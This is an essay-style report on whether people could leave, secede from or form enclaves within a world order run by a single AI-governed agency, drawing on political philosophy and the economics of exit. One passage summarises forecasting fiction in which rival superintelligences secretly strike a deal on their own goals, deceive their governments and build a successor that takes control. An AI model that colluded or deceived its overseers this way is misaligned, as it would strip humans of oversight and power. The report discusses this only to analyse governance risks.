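# Rights of exit, secession and protected enclaves under a unified AI-governed order

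## What would it mean to leave a world governed by one AI order?

A right of exit is the freedom of a person or group to leave a community, state or other arrangement. Political philosophers usually discuss it together with voice, which means complaint, argument, voting and protest from within, and with secession, the withdrawal of a group together with its territory. Most of their work assumes a world of many states, where anyone who leaves one country arrives in another. Some researchers think advanced AI could end that condition by bringing the whole world under a single top-level decision-maker, which might be an AI system, a human institution that uses AI, or a mixture of the two. In this report, "the central agency" means that decision-maker, and "the order" means the world under it.

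No AI-governed world order exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Talks between two rivals are far from a shared government, but it is easier to settle who could leave such an order, and on what terms, before one forms.

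### One agency at the top

The usual term for such an order is "singleton", which mathematicians use for a set with exactly one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) applied the word to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency has at least two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. An agency has these powers even if it never uses them, so one that could move borders whenever it chose, but never did, would still have the second.

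The definition leaves the form of the agency open. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else was strong enough to thwart. Bostrom also counts a moral code that has spread everywhere, with no office or machine in charge, provided that it coordinates the whole society and enforces itself. The code's followers would do this by favouring one another and monitoring compliance well enough that holdouts find it in their interest to join. His paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) adds a stable alliance of leading powers. The form matters a good deal to anyone who wants to leave, because a universal code, unlike a republic, has no office that a dissenter could petition.

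A world governed by a single agency could still contain many ways of life. Bostrom compares the variety within a singleton to that of a liberal democracy, where people pursue their own goals under one government. A superintelligent machine might be almost undetectable in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. *The Future of Human Evolution* argues that a singleton need not ban novelty and experiment, because it could still intervene later if some development threatened its constitution. Unusual communities would then be free to live differently, but only for as long as the central agency saw no danger in their doing so.

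A serious reason to want a singleton is that any singleton can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom lists several that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve, including arms races with weapons that could cause extinction and a race to colonise space that would use up its resources. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He also thought that a singleton with advanced surveillance and mind-control technology might be stable forever. Any defence of exit has to consider the benefits of a singleton as well as this danger, because a departing group that the central agency could not control might restart a race that the order had stopped.

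### How such an order might form

A single AI order could arise through a merger. The computer engineer Wei Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008) compares two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but permanently face managers and staff who pursue their own ends. Two AI systems might avoid both problems by building a third AI, transferring all their information and physical assets to it, and having it maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical scores for how good each outcome is), with the weights set by bargaining. Each would need to check the new system only once, during its construction. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge into a singleton voluntarily.

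The argument assumes goals that designers can write down and average, and advanced AI systems may not have goals in that form. If they do, the interests of a community outside the merger would count in the merged goal only to the extent that one of the original systems already gave them weight. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that humans could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, that merged AIs would not need such laws among themselves, so humans could not rely on the machines' own need for a legal system to protect human rights.

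Two works of fiction by forecasters show what a negotiated merger might look like. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), American and Chinese superintelligences persuade their governments to replace them both with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The humans believe they have made peace, but the two AIs have struck a compromise between their own distorted goals, and the successor has no rival left to check it. In a loose sequel, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AIs design a system of the same name to enforce a public arms-control treaty and a secret division of outer space. A US-led world government follows on Earth. Both stories illustrate that the parties to a merger could settle its terms without the knowledge of most of the people who would live under them, though neither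 is evidence that events would go this way.

A single AI order could also arise without a merger. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe how in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note on what might follow the first successful project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The project must decide whose instructions its AGI will ultimately follow, and the most obvious choice is its own governing board. If the AGI then rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence, the board gains what they call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The board could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and block anyone else from building a rival system. The project might hand power back, but only if it chose to.

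How likely this is depends on how fast AI progress accelerates, for how long, and in how few hands. Forethought presents the note as work in progress with weakly held conclusions. Other countries might also stop the process partway, for example by threatening war or cutting off parts needed to make chips unless the leader shared its AI. MacAskill and Hadshar favour a coalition of democracies, under an interim agreement that the members must renegotiate after a set number of years. Countries outside the coalition would get no vote, but they would receive large benefits and "credible reassurances" that nobody would later violate their sovereignty. Since these countries would never have joined the order, they would need protection from its interference more than a right to leave it.

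### Four kinds of leaving

A hypothetical religious community of a few hundred farming families lives in a valley. Its members refuse to let AI diagnose or treat them, or judge their disputes, but the central agency runs AI medical care and AI courts everywhere. For these families, "leaving" could mean at least four things, and people can easily mistake a promise of one for a promise of another.

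**Internal exit** means moving from one community to another while remaining under the same central agency. A family from the valley could settle in a district where human doctors still practise. A daughter who wanted the AI clinic could move to a city without anyone's permission. Internal exit lets individuals choose among the ways of life available within the order, but it doesn't help the family if every district uses AI judges or if the central agency closes the last human clinic.

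An **opt-out** lets people stay where they are and escape a particular rule. In *Classifying Cultural Rights*, the political theorist Jacob Levy treats such exemptions as a separate class and describes them as liberties that individuals exercise when a general law burdens their group in a distinctive way. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who limit their use of modern technology, have obtained many. They object on religious grounds to organised insurance, and in 1965 the US Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security, the public pension scheme. The Supreme Court refused in 1982 to extend the exemption to Amish who worked for wages, but in 1988 Congress granted it to those whose employers were also Amish. The authority that made the rule also decides who is exempt, and it can widen or narrow the exemption step by step.

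The philosopher Brian Barry thought exemptions incoherent in general. If a law violates liberty without good reason, the state should repeal it for everyone, and if the law is justified, the state should enforce it for everyone. Levy answers that a law can be a minor nuisance to most people and a deep offence to a few, so keeping it with an exception may be better than repealing it or enforcing it on everyone, unless the state's interest is overriding. His answer works fairly well for the valley's medicine, since an adult who declines an AI diagnosis mostly risks only their own health, though a contagious disease or a sick child would change the calculation. It works less well for the courts, because a judgment binds two parties and permission to ignore AI judges does not settle who should hear a quarrel over a fence. For that, the community needs someone else to recognise its own judges.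 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such recognition separately from exemptions and gives the example of religious courts with jurisdiction over family law.

Recognised courts are a step towards an **enclave**, a community that governs itself under different rules inside a larger order that could overpower it. The valley would have its own judges, clinics and rules about land and machinery, and it could keep AI services out. With an opt-out, a community asks for exceptions to someone else's rules, whereas an enclave writes its own. But someone must enforce those rules, and the Amish would hesitate to do that. As Levy notes, they believe Christians should have no part in the force that states use, and they ordinarily refuse even to bring lawsuits. For some communities, a secure opt-out would therefore be better than more self-government.

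The fourth kind is **secession** or, more fully, **external exit**. By seceding, the families would make their valley a separate jurisdiction outside the order. External exit would put them entirely beyond the central agency's authority and reach, wherever they then lived. Real farming communities have done something close to this. After conflicts with the Canadian authorities over schooling and military service, about 1,800 Mennonites, members of a Christian tradition related to the Amish, moved to Paraguay in the 1920s, and between 5,000 and 8,000 went to Mexico, according to the Canadian Museum of Immigration at Pier 21's *Mennonites and Canadian Accommodation*. They were roughly a fifth of the 40,000 or so Mennonites involved. They could leave Canada's authority because Paraguay and Mexico were separate sovereign states, and a fully unified order would have no such states outside it.

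### Why full exit would end the singleton

A singleton is a world order with a single highest decision-maker, so by definition it leaves no independent territory within reach for people to move to. Bostrom says that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Suppose some farming families founded a settlement on Mars that the central agency could not control. The settlement would be a second decision-maker with nobody above it, so the order would no longer be a singleton, even if the settlers were peaceful and unarmed. Control over territory is one of a singleton's defining powers, and the central agency could not allocate the settlement's land.

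If the central agency could instead retake the settlement at any time but chose not to, the singleton would survive and the settlers would not have fully left it. They would live in a very remote enclave. The valley on Earth would also be an enclave if only the agency's own restraint kept it independent, even if the agency recognised it as a sovereign state and promised never to interfere. When there are many powers, legal independence usually brings some practical protection, because neighbours and rivals have their own reasons to object to a conquest. Under a single power, a territory can be legally independent and have no such protection.

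A group that travelled far enough could be wholly free of the order without ending it. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. Within a singleton's reach, though, full external exit would require it to give up being a singleton. Internal exit, opt-outs and enclaves are much smaller concessions, and all of them leave the central agency with the highest authority.

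An actual order might not fully meet the definition. If a coalition dominated most of the world but could not subdue a few nuclear-armed states, people could still flee to those states, much as people once fled to Canada. The hard case for exit rights is a central agency with no such gaps in its control.

### What disappears with the last rival

Bostrom warned that if a singleton went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it. States go bad too, he wrote, but other states limit the damage. A country with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Its people may emigrate, foreign powers may intervene, and better technology may filter in from abroad. The example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of these protections would operate in a bad singleton. Emigration rescues those who leave and, on the economist Albert Hirschman's account of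 exit and voice, can also press a ruler to treat those who stay better.

He suggested a partial remedy in a single sentence: a good singleton might deliberately maintain "an internal ecology of different societies" to reduce the hazard. The valley would then have a purpose beyond the happiness of its inhabitants. If AI medicine went wrong without anybody noticing, the rest of the world could compare itself with a population that had never used it. Families elsewhere who lost faith in AI judges would have somewhere to move. Internal variety could therefore restore the power of example and some of the value of emigration, but not foreign intervention, since every society would be weaker than the central agency.

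The remedy also depends on the good will of the agency it is meant to guard against. A singleton that had turned bad would have little reason to preserve communities that showed its subjects a better life, and it could close them. Bostrom's internal ecology could protect people in that case only if the central agency had already bound itself irreversibly, perhaps through a constitution that AI systems enforce.

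## Does the threat of leaving restrain a ruler who has no rivals?

Emigration can protect even those who stay if the ruler would rather govern better than lose more people. Most research on this effect starts from Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when firms, organisations and states decline.

### How leaving and complaining work together

When a product or public service gets worse, customers or citizens can leave (exit) or complain and organise for change (voice). People who leave usually don't give a reason, so a firm that loses sales or a government that loses population has to work out what went wrong. Voice takes more effort than exit and often succeeds only if many people join in, but managers can learn from complaints what to fix.

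Easy exit can weaken voice. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about teaching tend to notice first, and some of them can afford a private school. Once they move their children, the school loses the people most likely to make it improve. Its officials may even be glad to hear fewer complaints, as the political scientist Leonard Schoppa notes in *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), a review of recent research based on Hirschman's book.

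Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is an attachment that keeps people in an organisation they could leave. It delays exit, so the most critical members spend longer trying to improve things from inside. The delay helps most if they might still leave. A school can ignore a parent who would never leave, and it has no time to respond to one who leaves after the first bad lesson. Brian Barry, the critic of exemptions, called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler" that could account for almost any outcome. He added that unhappy people can also stay and say nothing.

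A strong enough threat to leave can make complaint unnecessary. Schoppa describes a game-theoretic version of Hirschman's theory that uses the Wallenberg family as its example. The family controlled about 40% of the Swedish stock market, and even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the Wallenbergs could move their money abroad. In this model, citizens have influence only if they can leave without losing much and the government needs them to stay.

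### Emigration and the state

Rulers have very little power where people can leave very easily. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, gives the example of the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whose families joined another band if their chief was too demanding or failed to find enough food. He concluded that a state cannot exist if its people can leave with almost no difficulty and do so whenever they are dissatisfied. But he added that such societies were no match for the centralised states that arose elsewhere.

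Nineteenth-century European governments allowed mass emigration, and it mostly suited them. The ships to America carried many actual or potential anarchists, socialists and reformers. One study of Italy before the First World War found that higher emigration was associated with fewer socialist votes. Hirschman suspected that these departures also made it safer for governments to extend the vote to those who remained.

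Two small states later came to fear emigration. Between 1956 and 1961, about 15 of every 1,000 people left Ireland each year, and in 1958 its politicians agreed on a national economic plan meant to give people reasons to stay. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman left open whether the plan or a weaker British economy was responsible. East Germany was losing people to West Germany, and in 1961 its government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. A ruler who needs to keep people may treat them better, but may also stop them from leaving.

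In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans began leaving through it in large numbers. Protest at home grew as they left. This led Hirschman (1993) to revise his theory, which had treated emigration as weakening protest. Emigration and protest, which people had earlier experienced mainly as alternatives, had combined to bring down the regime. The departures exposed the government's weakness and emboldened people who had no wish to go. Some protesters chanted "We want out" and others "We are staying here". Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that under tight surveillance people need an outside trigger, such as a wave of departures, before they start to organise.

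The exodus that helped trigger the East German protests of 1989 depended on other countries. Hungary chose to open its border, West Germany took the emigrants in, and the Soviet Union did not send troops to save the East German regime. Dissidents in a fully unified order could count on none of this. If Pfaff is right, losing the last foreign destination would close an escape route and also make protest harder to start.

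### What a rival jurisdiction is worth

The economist Charles Tiebout gave an optimistic account of exit in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Economists had doubted that any market could reveal how much people want public services, since people can enjoy many of them without paying. Tiebout answered that people reveal how much they want local services when they choose where to live. If one town has good schools and high taxes, and another has modest schools and low taxes, families will sort themselves between the two.

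His model assumes that residents can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so they need not stay near a job. It also assumes that one town's services neither help nor harm its neighbours, that each town has a size at which its services cost least per head, and that towns below that size try to attract newcomers. These are strong assumptions, though advanced AI could make the one about jobs more realistic if people came to live on income from machines. Hirschman objected that some people can afford to move far more easily than others. He wrote that this inequality and racial discrimination had partly ruined the big cities in the United States.

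A small calculation shows how a rival limits a ruler. A resident earns 100 wherever she lives. A neighbouring jurisdiction with equally good services would tax her 20, and moving would cost her 10, so leaving would give her 70. This is her outside option, meaning what she gets if she walks away. She will stay as long as her own ruler leaves her at least 70, so the ruler can take at most 30. In general:

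*highest tax before people leave = rival's tax + cost of moving*

If the rival cut its tax to 5, the most the resident's own ruler could charge her would fall to 15, and she would benefit without moving. If the rival's tax stayed at 20 but moving cost 40 instead of 10, her ruler could charge up to 60.

Some kinds of wealth are easier to move than others. Montesquieu thought that bills of exchange, which let merchants send money abroad without a trace, had compelled rulers to govern more wisely. Adam Smith observed that capital is harder to tax than land because it can easily leave the country. Hirschman thought that by the 1970s this kind of exit was often doing harm, because owners were moving capital out of countries whose governments wanted to tax the rich or share growth more fairly. Critics of exit have a good point here, since the threat of losing capital can prevent fair reforms as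 well as restrain greedy rulers.

People can also threaten to secede and take their territory with them. The economists James Buchanan and Roger Faith, in *Secession and the Limits of Taxation* (1987), modelled a ruling coalition that taxes a productive group, pays for public services and keeps the surplus. If the group secedes, it escapes the tax but must pay for its own services. If those services would cost 15 per person, and the separation another 5, the coalition can tax each person at most 20 before secession becomes worthwhile. It can take more if services would cost more per person in a small new state. Secession doesn't require anyone to move, but the threat works only if the old ruler could not retake the territory.

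If the first example had no rival ruler, the resident could still move, but the same ruler would tax her wherever she went, so she would no longer have an outside option of 70. The ruler could take 50 or 80 without losing her. Only limits that don't depend on exit would remain. People who keep too little of their income may work less or hide some of it, and the ruler may make concessions because of the risk of revolt, as in the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of democratisation.

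Closing the exits might even strengthen voice. Hirschman expected owners of capital in the largest countries to work harder to persuade the public and to accept more reforms, because they had nowhere better to send their capital. Schoppa extends the point to citizens in general. In an example he borrows, a dictator considers raising the price of water fivefold. Everyone needs water and nobody can escape the increase alone, so people have a strong reason to act together. If the dictator raises the price in stages, he can see the first protests and stop before they threaten his rule. Schoppa expects governments to respond least when exit is possible but fairly difficult, because too few people leave for the government to worry, and those who stay are less likely to organise.

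This is probably the best reason to think that a world without exits could have a responsive government, but its strength depends on why the ruler listens. The dictator fears an uprising and does not know how much people will bear. Elected governments want votes, and even a purely greedy ruler wants a healthy economy to tax next year. A central agency with automated police and detailed surveillance might have no uprising to fear, and it could learn how people were faring without hearing from them. If machines also ran the economy, the agency would not need people's work.

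### A ruler who loses nothing

Suppose there is a rival again, but machines do all the work. The ruler's machines produce 100 for each resident, and the ruler pays each resident an allowance of 40. The rival pays 80 and moving still costs 10, so a resident who left would have 70 and be better off by 30. Her departure, which cost the ruler up to 30 in tax in the earlier example, now saves the ruler 40, so the ruler has no reason to raise the allowance to keep her. She can still gain by leaving, but her neighbours who cannot afford to move gain nothing from her freedom to go.

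The threat of leaving restrains a ruler only if people have somewhere to go that the ruler does not control, and the ruler loses something when they leave. The loss could be money, soldiers or prestige. It could also be moral, if the ruler cares about its people, though such a ruler needs less restraining.

People may also have trouble finding somewhere to go if no ruler needs them. Tiebout's small towns want newcomers because new residents help pay for the schools and roads. A town that lives on a fixed income from machines must split it among more people whenever someone arrives. The rival in the example might therefore refuse to admit the resident, let alone pay her 80.

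A ruler who needs nobody has less reason to hold people against their will. European states had long prohibited emigration, and according to Hirschman they permitted it freely in the nineteenth century partly because it never deprived their growing industries of workers. He also cites a theory that plentiful free land encourages slavery. Workers who could easily farm for themselves have little reason to work for a lord, so a lord who needs their labour may force them to stay. Full automation would remove that motive. A central agency might readily let the valley's farming families leave, unless it wanted their land or feared what they would build.

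A ruler who doesn't care whether people leave could be dangerous to those who stay. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that capital and labour have depended on each other throughout history, and that capable AI and humanoid robots would end this dependence. Economic and political elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a basic income for people replaced by machines. They might eventually see "no reason for the masses to exist". Carvalho describes this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

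### Would a state that lives on AI still need its people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a similar argument about ordinary states. If a state gets most of its money by taxing AI profits instead of its citizens' labour, they argue, it "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation", though redistribution might keep people from starving. The argument draws on research into rentier states, such as the Gulf oil producers, which live on resource income and depend little on taxing their people.

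Goldstein and Salib reply in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) that the comparison with rentier states fails. The theory of rentier states, as the economist Hazem Beblawi set it out, concerns income that comes mainly from abroad and takes only a few people to collect. A Gulf state also owns its oil, whereas a state rich in AI might tax machines that belong to its citizens. If the owners refused to pay or threatened to shut down production, the state would lose revenue, as it would in a strike today. Redistribution would also help more people buy a share in AI, so the state would depend on more people.

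This reply depends heavily on who owns the AI. Goldstein and Salib list four possibilities: the government owns one dominant AGI, a handful of companies compete fiercely, cheap models put good AI in most people's hands, or billions of AI agents own themselves and sell their labour. They accept that democratic politics could work very differently in each case. A tax strike would be most powerful if ownership were broad. Citizens would have nothing to withhold if the government owned the only AGI that mattered, which is the case most like a unified order.

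Even private ownership may do little to restrain a central agency, because owners can strike only if the state cannot take their machines and run them itself. Goldstein and Salib say that if one private company owned all the AI labour, a democracy could easily expropriate it and share out the proceeds. They mean this to reassure voters, but it also suggests that legal ownership is weak protection against whoever holds final authority. An agency that controlled taxation and territory worldwide could presumably seize a data centre too, and with its own AI engineers it would not need the owners' staff to run it.

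Goldstein and Salib's argument about elections is stronger. A leader who must win a majority needs voters, however the state gets its money. Norway has large oil revenues and a responsive government. They attribute that responsiveness to the government's need for democratic consent and for private companies' help. An elected central agency would likewise have a reason to keep its supporters. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still relies on human soldiers and officials. It is therefore weak evidence about a state in which AI could do every job, including that of the police who would remove a defeated leader from office.

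Goldstein and Salib also doubt that any institution would become so dominant. They write that none in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that regular elections and the separation of powers help to prevent it. If so, the order may never form, but that would not help people already living under one. On revenue, Goldstein and Salib seem right about a world of many democracies with privately owned AI, while *Gradual Disempowerment* seems more accurate about an order whose central agency can take the machines.

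### Competition inside the order

A central agency could still let communities compete for residents. In the valley of farming families, say, the local council collects 20 from each household. A nearby town collects 15, the central agency collects 30 in both places, and moving costs 10. A household would pay 50 to stay and 55 to move, so the council can raise its tax to 25 before anyone gains by leaving. But because the agency's tax is the same in both places, the agency could double it to 60 without giving anyone a reason to move.

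Competition could restrain the valley's council quite well. The families farm largely with their own labour, so each one that leaves takes away workers, skills and a contribution to the common costs. A community that refuses AI needs its members more than most others in the order would, so it has more reason to keep them content. A town that lived on a fixed grant of AI income would have less reason to do so. The agency could change that by paying every community for each resident, much as a school voucher pays a school for each pupil.

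Even then, people might have too few communities to choose from. Schoppa doubts that vouchers always force schools and hospitals to improve, because most families have only a few within reach and a provider can often replace one family with another. Having a little choice may make people less inclined to organise against a provider without enabling them to force it to improve by leaving. The order would need many communities with room for newcomers, and help for families who could not afford to move.

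Even if such competition worked well, the agency would lose nothing when a family moved. It would collect the same 30 in the town as in the valley and send its payment for that family to a different council. It might even gain, since competition that kept local taxes low would leave residents with more income for it to tax. If the agency wanted to govern well, it could study where people went and change the rules they were fleeing, but it could also ignore their moves, because they would still be its subjects anywhere inside the order.

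## What makes an individual's right to leave a community real?

Moving between communities may be the only exit most people in a unified order would have, so it matters whether they could actually use it. The central agency might not mind when someone moves, but the parents, neighbours or church they leave behind might. A community can allow everyone to leave and still contain people who have no practical way to do so. Political philosophers have argued for decades about what anyone owes such people, mostly when discussing religious and ethnic minorities in liberal states.

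### Kukathas's case for exit alone

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas holds that freedom to leave is almost all the protection a member needs. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compares a free society to a sea with many islands, each a community with its own rules, and people may move between them.

Baccarini and Perhat set out Kukathas's argument in *Living According to Conscience* (2021) before criticising it. Kukathas thinks conscience is the most important human motive, so it is wrong to force people to live in a way they cannot in good conscience accept. People often follow their conscience together with others who share their beliefs, so they need freedom of association, which includes the freedom to stop associating. Some of the groups they form will reject equality between the sexes, or free speech, and a state that imposed those values on such a group would force its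 members to live against their consciences. Kukathas concludes that the state should let a community live illiberally, provided that it does not enslave its members or physically force them to stay, and that communities should tolerate one another on the same terms.

Kukathas would not give minorities special help either, as Norton points out in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003), a review of the book. On this view, the valley of farming families could forbid its members to use AI courts and expel those who did, but it could not ask outsiders to preserve its way of life.

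Many liberals disagree because they put autonomy, the ability to examine one's life and choose another, above toleration. The philosopher Will Kymlicka values a culture because it gives people options, so he would not tolerate a culture that denied girls an education. Kukathas replies with the example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his district and could not easily evaluate his beliefs. But the fisherman is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skill and finds meaning in his religion. He might even have an interest in avoiding challenges to his beliefs.

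In a second example, Fatima lives in a village where her role is to be a wife and mother. She has accepted this role, and nobody would stop her if she left. Kukathas counts her as free even if she does not know that she could leave, because she has not rejected her life and nobody is forcing it on her.

Nor does he think that having a lot to lose by leaving makes someone unfree. An employer who raises a worker's pay to keep her makes it more expensive for her to resign, but does her no wrong. Communities often do something similar when they give people friends, work and a faith, because those people then have more to lose by leaving. If such losses measured unfreedom, some of the happiest communities would be among the least free. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath, 2010) cites a similar remark by Jacob Levy, that a culture people can leave without losing anything cannot be considered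 a culture.

The wage example covers only one way of raising the cost of leaving. Suppose the worker earns 50 and could earn 45 elsewhere, so resigning would cost her 5. If her employer raises her pay to 60, resigning would cost her 15, and she is better off. If the employer instead persuades every other firm to offer her no more than 35, resigning would also cost her 15, but she has gained nothing, and the employer could cut her pay to 36 without losing her. A community that keeps its girls out of school is acting more like the employer in the second case, because it makes leaving harder by worsening their options elsewhere.

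### Okin's reply and Kukathas's answer

The feminist political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that many women have a right of exit in law but not in practice. In some communities, girls receive less education than their brothers and have lower standing. As Cannold explains in *Multiculturalism and Feminism*, cultures that discriminate against women also shape women's beliefs about what they are entitled to. A woman who has heard since childhood that she exists to be a wife and mother may never consider leaving, and if she does, she may have no way to earn a living. Okin concluded that those who most need to leave are often the least able to. She wanted liberal states to secure "realistic rights of exit", and she held that an individual's right to leave must override any right of the group.

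An unequal ability to leave can also harm women who want to stay. If men can leave a community easily and women cannot, its leaders have more reason to listen to the men's complaints.

Kukathas (2012), in *Exit, freedom, and gender*, defends the principle of simple exit, which asks outsiders only to refuse to recognise any power of a group to hold people against their will. According to Martínez Vera (2013), in *Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple*, a critical study of the essay, Kukathas answers Okin by saying that the worse a woman's situation is, the stronger her incentive to leave, and that the capacity to leave grows out of this incentive. Kukathas thinks reform should come from inside the group, with state intervention as a last resort, because states often cannot solve the problem and may make it worse. He concedes that simple exit will not satisfy everyone,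 but says that no alternative will either.

The claim about incentives is the weakest part of this answer, because the same treatment can make a woman more eager to leave and less able to do so. Suppose a woman would gain 60 by escaping her community's rules and lose 50 by leaving. She would leave. If the community had also taken her out of school at ten, she might gain 90 by escaping but lose 120, because without an education she would struggle to live anywhere else. She would then stay, even though her life in the community was worse.

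Kukathas's warning about the state is better supported. For much of the twentieth century, Canadian and Australian authorities took Indigenous children from their families in the name of the children's welfare, and did them great harm. Prosecution can also hurt the people it is meant to help, since a woman whose husband goes to prison may lose the household's income. A recent American case is more mixed, because officials acted too broadly against real abuse. Texas officials removed 439 children and young women from a ranch owned by the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous sect, after allegations of rape and forced underage marriage. Ben-Porath notes that the removal went against the expressed wishes of some of the women. The Texas courts soon ordered the state to return most of the children, but the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, later received a life sentence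 for sexually assaulting two girls.

Norton sensibly concludes from the record of failed interventions that states should be cautious but may sometimes be right to intervene. Mistakes in either direction could do more harm under a central agency. It could take children from their parents everywhere at once on a mistaken theory of their welfare, and no family could flee to another state. If it wrongly refused to intervene, no other government could shelter the victims.

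Kukathas's essay opens with an 1899 letter by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese noblewoman who longed to escape the strict customs of her country. She thought she could have broken with tradition, but her love for her parents held her back. No state could remove that obstacle to leaving, or should try to. A woman who would have to give up the people she loves most may need better rules within her community more than she needs a way out.

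### When staying is not agreement

Churches, universities and families impose rules that would be plainly unjust if a state imposed them. Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, observes that members who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". Few people would accept that answer from a government. A dictatorship with open borders would be better than one with closed borders, but its censorship would still be unjust to those who stayed. Defenders of illiberal groups therefore need to explain why the right to leave excuses such rules in a church if it does not excuse them in a state.

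They could say that leaving a church is much easier than leaving a country. Green thinks the relevant question is whether the risks are so much smaller that members need no rights besides exit. The risks probably are that small for someone who joined a church at thirty and has a job elsewhere, but they are not for someone born into a community that provides her home, work, marriage and friends. She might find it easier to emigrate with her family than to move ten miles without them.

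*Beyond exit rights* (Weinstock, 2005) describes a prominent view that if nothing objective prevents someone from leaving a group that treats her harshly, the state should infer from her staying that she values membership more than an end to the treatment. But her staying shows only how she ranks the two options she has. It doesn't show that she approves of the treatment, just as handing a wallet to an armed robber doesn't show approval of robbery.

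In *The Right to Emigrate*, Sharp (2023) questions the view, held by some philosophers in the tradition of John Locke, that people who go on living in a country tacitly consent to its authority. Valid consent requires people to know that they are giving it, to have adequate information, and to have an alternative that is not too burdensome. Most residents have never thought of living in their country as consent, and emigrating is often very burdensome. Sharp doubts that governments could fix this by paying people's moving expenses, since some burdens are inherent in leaving and people also have a moral right to stay where they are.

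In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), the philosopher Michael Otsuka imagines an archipelago with more habitable islands than anyone needs and quick, cheap travel between them. Any group can found a society on an empty island and still leave equally good land for everyone else. Someone who dislikes every existing society can settle alone and form a "monity", a state with one citizen. With alternatives this good, Otsuka argues, even a harsh and unequal society can be legitimate, because its members freely chose it. Bertram (2004), in *Libertarianism without inequality (6)*, gives the example of a society modelled on the court of Versailles. Its founders hold a fair lottery to decide who will be a duke and who a peasant, and the losers must accept the result.

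Otsuka's conditions are very demanding. The division into separate societies must not create or preserve unequal opportunities for welfare. Even a theocracy must educate its young people well enough to make free, rational and informed choices among societies, and to leave without endangering their well-being. When a reader objected that people who left would still lose their social networks, Otsuka replied that in his thought experiment they receive full compensation for all their losses, including severed ties. Kukathas also describes an archipelago of illiberal communities, but he sets none of these conditions. The inhabitants of his islands may be poor, uneducated and unaware of the others.

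Bertram objects that a person's choice at one time should not bind them for life. A young man might help found a theocracy that punishes people for abandoning its religion, and later lose his faith. On Otsuka's view, the state could legitimately punish him. Bertram points out that ordinary law often releases people from bad bargains, as in bankruptcy and divorce. Otsuka answers that such laws exist to protect the poor and powerless from exploitation and that equals would not need them, though he would set a higher standard of consent for permanent commitments than for reversible ones. Bertram seems right that this underrates ordinary human error, since rich and secure people also make rash promises. A good range of choices in early adulthood is a poor substitute for being able to leave later.

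### Leaving with nothing

The Canadian case *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) concerned Hutterites, Christians who farm in colonies and hold all their property in common. A colony in Manitoba had expelled two men who had adopted the beliefs of another church, and they sued for a share of its property. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. It treated the colony's farm as part of the church and held that the men had never owned a share of it as business partners would. Thurlow, a federal judge, later applied the ruling in an income tax case. He held that members had no right to the farm's profits, individually or collectively, and could claim only their subsistence. A Hutterite who suspected that he might one day lose his faith therefore had no wages to save in case he left.

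These men left with none of the wealth they had spent their working lives helping to build. Nobody had locked them in, and under Kukathas's principle they could count as free to leave throughout. Justice Pigeon, dissenting, argued that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that the colony's rules made this almost impossible for people born there.

The colony had a serious argument. Suppose 100 members jointly own land and equipment worth 10 million dollars. If each leaver could claim an equal share and 20 left, the colony would have to raise 2 million dollars, probably by selling land that the other 80 needed. A rule designed to let individuals leave could destroy the community for those who wished to stay. A smaller payment, based on years of work, would do less damage. A payment from public funds would do none, though taxpayers might reasonably ask why they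 should bear a cost created by the colony's rules.

When leaving means losing their home and livelihood, expulsion also becomes a powerful threat, and members are likely to think carefully before criticising their leaders. In 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce another Hutterite colony's expulsion of a member and the men who supported him, holding that the colony owed them proper notice that a meeting would consider expelling them. But the Court later ruled, according to infonews.ca's *Members of Ontario church cannot sue over expulsions from congregation*, that former members of an Ethiopian Orthodox congregation in Toronto had no legal recourse after their church expelled them for complaining that it had failed to act against an alleged heresy.

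### Five conditions for a usable right

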